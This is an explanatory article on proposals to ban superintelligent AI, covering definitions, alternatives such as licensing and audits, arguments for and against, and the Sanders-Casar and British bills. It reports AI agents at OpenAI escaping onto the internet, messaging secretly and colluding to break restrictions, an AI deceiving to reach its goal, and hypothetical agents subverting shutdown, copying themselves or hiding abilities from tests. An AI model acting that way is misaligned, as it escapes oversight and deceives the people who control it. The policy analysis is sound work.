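# Can advanced AI be banned? Regulation, activism and oversight as the alternatives

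## What "banning" AI could mean, and what else could be done

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from spam filters to programs that write software and hold conversations, and almost nobody proposes to outlaw all of it. Proposals for a ban concern the most capable systems that companies are building now, or systems beyond human ability that do not yet exist. Supporters argue that such systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Opponents answer that no government could enforce a ban, that rival states would not agree to one, or that it would do more harm than good. Many of them expect regulation and public pressure to grow instead, while others want development slowed or paused. Most of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use terms, particularly "ban" and "superintelligence", to mean quite different things.

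### The systems in dispute

The argument is mostly about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers train these models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its outputs improve. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

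Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays. Compute appeals to policymakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is only a rough measure of ability, because recent gains have come increasingly from extra training after the main run and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. The compute figure for the main run includes neither.

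An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. In November 2025, an interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Any ban would therefore start with fairly recent models already in circulation.

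Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, but writers draw the line in different places. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) defines superintelligent agents as ones that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence by its danger, as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An examiner could at least try to compare an AI with people, but nobody could safely test whether it could destroy humanity. The draft treaty therefore presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so in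 practice what it prohibits depends much more on those limits than on the definition.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time in 2025, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal on a computer with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report's evidence predates December 2025. Since then, the strongest systems have moved on to research mathematics, and as agents they complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a full day or longer. Governments have begun to plan for accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned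 that superintelligence is coming soon, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### Humanlike in ability, humanlike in manner

"Humanlike AI" has two largely unrelated meanings. The first is AI that matches people's abilities across most tasks, which the field calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%.

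Human-level AI would affect jobs, but advocates of a ban worry more that it would be able to do AI research. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors and reach substantially superhuman ability within months or a few years. Their draft treaty targets superintelligence but aims to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

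The other meaning concerns manner. An AI can present itself as a person, with a name, a tone of voice and apparent feelings, without matching human ability at much else. The clearest examples are AI companions, which developers design to simulate personal relationships. Tens of millions of people use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small minority show signs of becoming lonelier and socialising less. These signs don't establish whether the apps cause loneliness or attract people who are already lonely. Products already on sale carry risks of deception, dependence and misplaced trust.

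A rule written for AI that is humanlike in ability can miss AI that is humanlike in manner, and vice versa. A cap on training compute would not affect most companion apps, since a convincing companion does not need a frontier model. A rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines would not affect an agent that writes code and never talks to anyone. Manner is probably easier to put into law than ability, because a regulator can look at how a product addresses its users and how its maker advertises it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of whether the law might come to treat AI systems as persons, doubts that law can easily define a threshold of "likeness to a human mind" in computational terms.

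### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

The term "super intelligence" now needs care in American official documents. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the new name "an existing term of art", but the order does not adopt that term's existing meaning. It uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which would cover a program that recommends films: a machine-based system that, given human objectives, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

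Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording unless someone amends them, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The definition may change because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella found both the old and new terms on several departments' web pages. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new name for models at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

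After the September summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The agreement covered only the name and placed no limit on superhuman AI, though readers could mistake it for a policy on superintelligence. A law against "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it would outlaw all AI, including spam filters. From here on, "superintelligence" as one word always has the strict meaning.

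### What a ban can cover

A ban legally prohibits developing or using a defined kind of AI, with no fixed end date. Most of the difficulty is in defining what to prohibit. Lawmakers can target a capability, an amount of compute, a line of research or a use.

A ban on a capability targets what people fear, such as superintelligence, but a developer may not know whether a model has the capability until training is over and the ban has already been broken. A ban on compute avoids this problem by forbidding training runs above a set size. Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, far below the largest runs of 2025. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. Their proposal therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms, to be policed through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This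 would limit what scientists may study and publish, and is the most intrusive part of the proposal.

Banning a use is far easier than banning a technology. Scher and colleagues give the example of the international Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. States gave up little by agreeing to it, because armies, surgeons and factories could keep their other lasers. The protocol's central article does not prohibit testing a blinding laser or making one by accident, and it doesn't need to, because the harm comes from using the weapon on someone.

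A ban on superintelligence has none of these advantages. Its supporters think the harm could begin once the system exists, whatever its owner meant to use it for, and that one breach anywhere could be fatal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how demanding that standard is. It has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. That counts as a fair result for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues would consider a single such case with superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The success of past weapons bans is therefore good evidence about whether governments could prohibit, say, romantic chatbots for children, but much weaker evidence about whether they could prohibit superintelligence.

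### Measures short of a ban

A ban is the strictest of several possible responses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in a September 2026 bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Some well-known calls for a "prohibition" are moratoriums in this sense. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". About 68,000 people had signed it by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is also conditional, though they think the conditions might take decades to meet.

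Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI without stopping it. For example, a law could limit how much the largest permitted training run grows each year. Delaying a model's release also slows AI, but much less. An executive order of June 2026 includes a voluntary delay, in which developers may give the federal government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

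Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves it. Scher and colleagues would require such approval, along with monitoring, for medium-sized training runs. By its own terms, the June order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The remaining measures let the company decide whether to build. In an external audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims and controls. Six companies have promised to hire such auditors under the voluntary White House accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported the accord's launch, and in December 2026 Reuters reported the deadline for hiring the auditors. A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the authorities or the public certain facts. The European Union's code of practice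 for general-purpose AI is a softer version, under which companies that sign agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, when somebody answers for it in court. The June order also relies on liability, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

The order of strictness is only approximate. A licensing authority that never grants a licence has in effect imposed a ban, and a permanent ban would restrict nobody if no system ever met its definition. An audit may be strict or have almost no force, depending on whether the auditor can delay a release.

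### Three meanings of "AI cannot be banned"

People who say AI cannot be banned may mean that a ban could not be enforced, that it could not win political agreement, or that it would be wrong even if it were enforceable and had political agreement. They often switch between these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

Whether a ban can be enforced depends partly on technical questions: whether inspectors can find the chips and tell what they are being used for, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The record of earlier prohibitions also matters. Scher and colleagues think checking is practical today because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they concede that new methods of development could undermine it. *From Slaves to Synths* argues that prohibition alone seldom halts the spread of a technology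 and may drive it underground or offshore. Part of the dispute is over what "enforced" should mean. A law that large companies obey and a few outsiders evade could still slow progress a great deal, since most researchers want to publish and to work legally. That would satisfy someone who wants more time, but not someone who believes that one superintelligence, built anywhere, would mean the end of humanity.

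Whether a ban is politically possible depends on what governments and voters will accept, which can be judged from votes, polls, treaties and official statements. In late 2026, the American evidence mostly points against a ban. Cappelletti gives the Sanders-Casar bill little chance of passing Congress. In the opening of its June order, formally *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the United Nations Security Council in September against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. Even Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. However, Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that about two in three Americans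 in a Politico poll said advanced AI carries at least a "moderate" risk of destroying humanity. That poll measures worry, not support for a particular law. If advanced AI "cannot" be banned for political reasons, that means governments and voters will not accept a ban as things stand, and a serious accident or an election could change their position.

The claim that a ban would be wrong rests on comparing its harms with the dangers of going without one. Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their own proposal: people would forgo beneficial AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the controls would open some paths to authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Judging the claim requires estimates of that danger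 and of the medicine and prosperity a ban would delay, as well as any evidence that licensing or audits could provide similar safety with fewer drawbacks. Even perfect estimates would not settle the question, because people who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can still differ on how much they would give up to reduce them.

The answers are partly related. If only the scrupulous would obey a ban, for example, that is also a reason to think it would do harm, because the less scrupulous would be the ones left developing advanced AI. But each answer calls for a different response. Better ways of tracking chips would address doubts about enforcement without persuading anyone who thinks the ban itself is a mistake.

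## The case for banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban accept that it would have drawbacks but argue that the danger of superintelligence outweighs them. They generally reason that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, and that nobody could undo the result if control failed. They also argue that developers are close enough to building such an AI that the problem cannot wait, and that competition stops any one developer from halting alone. They conclude that governments should prohibit development, at least until someone demonstrates that control is possible.

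*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the bluntest version of the case. The institute also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. Other supporters of a ban claim only that the chance of extinction is too high to accept, so a reader can accept the case for a ban without sharing the book's certainty.

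### Whether anyone could control it

The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons in September 2026 that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, traces the problem to training and explains that engineers can test what a trained model is good at without knowing how it works. Miotti cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models.

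Recent accidents give the claim some support. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a release by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident disclosed in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

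One objection is that people often control things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it worked. Researchers may also find ways to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Miotti replies that AI capabilities are growing much faster than the research into understanding and controlling them. Another reply is that aspirin does not adapt to a doctor's precautions, whereas the OpenAI agents worked around the precautions meant to contain them. Still, one company's failure to contain its agents in one incident does not show that containment is impossible. The evidence supports the more modest claim that nobody knows how to do it yet, which is enough for the argument if the burden of proof falls on the builders.

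An AI that nobody controls might still be harmless, so Yudkowsky and Soares also have to argue that it would be dangerous. They argue in their book that training gives a model drives its developers did not choose, and that a superintelligence pursuing almost any such drive would have a use for the resources people live on and a reason to stop people from interfering. Their case depends on how far those drives would stray from the intended ones. People might survive imperfect control if training instils roughly decent aims, but they would not if small errors grow as the system becomes more capable. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about far more capable systems.

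### How close developers are

The leading companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the firm first of all "a superintelligence research company". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Some narrower abilities already alarm governments. Miotti also quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

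None of this shows when superintelligence could arrive. Breaking into computers is only one skill, and company presidents have an interest in making their products sound important. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of "considerable debate and uncertainty" about both human-level AI and superintelligence, but added that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

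Miotti argues that governments must act early even if superintelligence is far off, because a ban is enforceable only while development remains large and visible. Building frontier AI currently takes as much electricity as a city uses, and chips that come almost entirely from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could shrink those requirements so much that inspectors could no longer find the work and terrorist groups could afford it.

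Shrinking requirements are a good reason to start a ban soon, but they also count against a ban that has to last. If they keep shrinking, one that works in 2027 will be harder to maintain in 2037, however early it began. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well. Supporters who want only to limit large data centres have not dealt with this problem.

### Why companies do not stop alone

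Several AI executives say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development on the same condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, another release by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects these remarks. According to the senator's September release, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised in writing to stop or delay development if a model outgrows their safeguards, but none has taken meaningful steps to back up the promise.

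An executive can safely make such remarks as long as the condition is unlikely to be met, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do. The companies' conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking ability, which shows that a company can give up sales for the sake of safety. But Anthropic had already built the model and later released a scaled-back version to the public, and withholding a product is much easier than declining to develop it while rivals carry on.

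Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argues that safe superintelligence requires a global ban. One of Miotti's points helps explain why. Even if a scientist discovered how to control a superintelligence, without government intervention nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with an uncontrolled one. The careful developer would need everyone else to hold off while it did the slower work, and only a prohibition could guarantee that.

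The same competition exists between countries, which complicates the case for a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a ban in Congress, acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump, who calls AI in general "superintelligence", told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

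In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Some government might well take that bet. A leader who believed that the project meant certain death would not, and would help to enforce a treaty out of fear. If a government remained unconvinced, they think the other powers should threaten force and, as a last resort, use it. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

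Their answer is consistent, but it depends on world leaders adopting a belief that many AI researchers do not hold. By their own account, a leader who thinks the risk is only 5 percent might defect. Their other example, North Korea, also fits their argument poorly. They note that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war, but they think that just building superintelligence would be fatal.

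### A mistake nobody could correct

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who spent much of his career on nuclear weapons, compares their dangers with those of superintelligence in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. A nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, but Browne expects a superintelligence to do all three. He recalls that before the first atomic test, in 1945, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that the risk was negligible. Browne writes that today's leading AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance.

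The comparison is fair, though it proves less than Browne suggests. The physicists could calculate the risk because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a theory that would yield a comparable figure for superintelligence, but the lack of a reassuring figure doesn't show that the risk is high. A government would still have to decide whether to permit an experiment whose risk nobody can estimate well, and most safety regulators would refuse permission on that basis.

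Critics can point out that AI has so far failed in small ways that people could fix. OpenAI, for example, eventually discovered what its agents were doing. On this view, engineers will learn from a long series of minor accidents, as they did with aircraft. Supporters answer that this works only while the overseers are stronger than the system. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, predicts that if a superintelligence is made with today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". Who is right depends on whether AI's abilities will rise gradually enough for minor accidents to come before any major one and resemble it. The recent incidents suggest that at least some warnings do arrive early, but also that companies can receive them and continue development.

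### Permanent or conditional

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in. Browne signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and by his count more than 800 other public figures. Miotti lists supporters who agree on very little else, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

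Part of that breadth comes from the statement's brevity. It does not define superintelligence or name anyone to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus or the public has consented. The first condition is also a problem because the only conclusive test of a method for controlling superintelligence would be to use it on a superintelligence, which the ban forbids. Researchers could test the method on weaker systems, but they would then have to persuade their colleagues that it would still work on a much stronger one, which the two sides already disagree about. A conditional ban could therefore last indefinitely without anyone intending it to.

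Senator Bernie Sanders wants both "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios. Miotti calls for an international prohibition and names no condition for lifting it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to gain time, and write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". They are therefore closer to the conditional camp of Browne and Scher et al. than their absolute tone suggests.

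Either kind of ban would initially prohibit the same work, and a later Congress or Parliament could repeal a "permanent" one by an ordinary vote. The distinction matters more for a treaty, because governments would want to know in advance what would release them from it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September, having changed the definition of superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned human-level AI as well, and perhaps Astra, if Brockman's remark of the same day was right. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks,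 according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is still a lower bar than far exceeding people in nearly all domains. A second definition, based on danger, covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples, as Roll Call reported them, are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Casar described a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch for. Out-Law News reports that AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have already disclosed a case of an AI tool using deception to reach its goal, so an outright ban on deceptive systems could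 apply to models now in use. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder approach, in which regulators would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction only of superintelligence itself.

A separate provision would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used at least ten times that much, so the pause would halt frontier development in the United States. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because there is no final date, the pause would stay in force if Congress created the department but didn't fund it. A government in a hurry could also end the pause early by hiring staff and writing lenient rules. Ending it wouldn't require anyone to show that superintelligence could be controlled, because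 superintelligence would remain permanently banned.

The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of experts, and would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public. This licensing system would probably affect companies' daily work more than the ban itself. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the senator's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

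The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors want to use export controls and coordination with allies for the same purpose. But the American ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries signed, which is what industry critics dislike most about the bill.

Some of the bill's support comes from inside the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, backed a ban "for the foreseeable future", a more cautious phrase than the bill's "permanent". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, declined to endorse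 the bill and asked for "a more measured approach". The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. A British law alone would bind researchers in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not those in California or China.

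ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human ability, so an AI that outperformed people at most tasks would stay legal if it posed no such threat. On a broad reading, the definition might already cover a model like Mythos, if it could do to British intelligence systems what Rudd said it did to American ones.

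Where the American bill relies on a pause and a compute threshold, the British draft tries to control what leads to superintelligence:

- Large suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills in their models: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. The draft is concerned with models that can do these things with little or no human direction.
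- Automated AI research would become a crime where the AI shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each main stage.

The last of these would constrain AI companies soonest, since they increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Human researchers could still use AI as an assistant, but they would have to approve the direction of the work at each stage.

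Recklessness would be enough for a conviction. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, the court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence and then decide whether the developer had properly considered that risk. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary industry code would be a defence to deliberate development. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the destruction of the model's weights. These penalties are much harsher than the American ones and would apply to automated AI research as well as to superintelligence. But the draft requires ministers to publish evidence that their precautions against the four skills go no further than the threat demands, and to review that evidence at least every six months.

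The bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach, but it is considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

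Without the government's support the bill has very little chance. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but guarantees the bill almost no parliamentary time afterwards. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, and the bill has not become law. Its supporters have also raised the subject in Parliament by other means. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who wants binding restrictions on superintelligence, was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI in November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first Commons debate on the subject.

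## The case that a ban would fail or do harm

People oppose a ban on superintelligence for different reasons. Some want no special limits on AI, or as few as possible, and the Trump administration is the most powerful of these opponents. Others think advanced AI needs rules, but not a ban. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI's use in bioweapons research is "a real threat model, obviously". Yet Ball argued against the prohibition proposed by the Statement on Superintelligence in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira.

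The main arguments against a ban come mostly from people like Ball. The administration makes one of the same arguments, about competition, and adds some of its own.

### The administration's reasons

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but denied playing down the risk (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

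Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave a different reason on Fox News. He said a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing it, and that the government already has enough tools for such problems. *白宫反问AI公司* (凤凰网, 2026), which covered the interview, also reported that Trump had just promised to do nothing that might "stifle" AI, while announcing an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control.

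These reasons are hard to reconcile. If winning the race matters as much as Trump says, a company that took Kratsios's advice would hurt the country. The executives had asked for a joint slowdown because none of them wants to stop alone. A government that expected none of the predicted accidents would have little use for an AI Force. The serious reason is rivalry with China, which Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers central to the president's thinking.

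### Defining the offence

A ban has to tell developers what is illegal before they build it. If the law forbade any AI that could cause human extinction, a court would have nothing to act on until the extinction had happened. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from 2025, points out that ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague terms because society survives a wrong verdict. The essay also warns that legislators might copy the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build those systems internally. The Act's penalties are mostly fines, which a rich company can treat as a running cost.

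The lawyer wants a ban to work and replies as many supporters now do, by proposing to prohibit measurable precursors. Nuclear agreements use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a missile payload of 500 kg carried over 300 km. An AI ban could similarly use tested abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. The lawyer warns that unless someone defines these precursors, politicians will settle for a cap on compute and company lawyers will find ways around it.

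The nuclear comparison makes the idea look a little better than it is. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much skill at deception makes an AI uncontrollable. An arbitrary line can still be usable, as a hypothetical borderline case shows.

Suppose a company trains an agent that proves theorems and breaks into computers better than almost any specialist, but negotiates badly and often misreads diagrams. Whether the agent is legal under the Sanders-Casar bill's capability test depends on which tasks count. On a list of 100 tasks drawn mainly from office work, it might beat people on 70 and be illegal. If tasks from nursing, plumbing and diplomacy replaced some of those, it might beat people on 45 and be legal. Under the sponsors' earlier wording about easy modification, connecting the agent to a better vision model could change its legal status again.

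The bill's other definition is based on outcomes and, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar, includes the capability to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". No safe experiment could settle whether an agent able to enter classified networks meets this definition. A prosecutor would say that such an agent can undermine a government. The company would say that hacking is one of many skills a coup requires, and that the agent has never attempted a coup.

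Under a precursor rule, inspectors could put the agent in a sealed copy of a computer network at set stages of training. If it copied itself to another machine or disabled a shutdown command more often than the rule allowed, training would stop. Nobody would need to decide whether the agent was superintelligent. An agent that recognised the test might hide its abilities, but the company would at least know what the law required.

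The bill's drawback is its breadth. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the senator's office as listing "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities the bill would outlaw. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would therefore reach AI already in use. Restricting products people use now is harder to win support for than banning a machine that does not exist, although some supporters would call the bill's wider reach a good reason to pass it.

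Lawmakers may have a narrower target in AI that develops its own successors in a closed loop, with no human oversight. In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who opposes drastic limits on AI, called this a more "tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or a compute threshold. The British bill's offence of automated AI research covers much the same thing. Because a leading critic and a draft ban chose such similar targets, defining what to restrict looks difficult but not impossible.

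### The careful stop and the careless go on

Supporters of a ban say competition prevents companies from stopping alone, while opponents say it would make stopping dangerous. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that monitoring and delay cost money, so only a company with a lead can afford much of either. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker says the sponsorship did not affect his views.

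The writer Scott Alexander makes a related argument against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but does not want safety-minded people to rely entirely on walking away from AI companies. If no global pause comes, he would have the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when rivals are about to overtake them.

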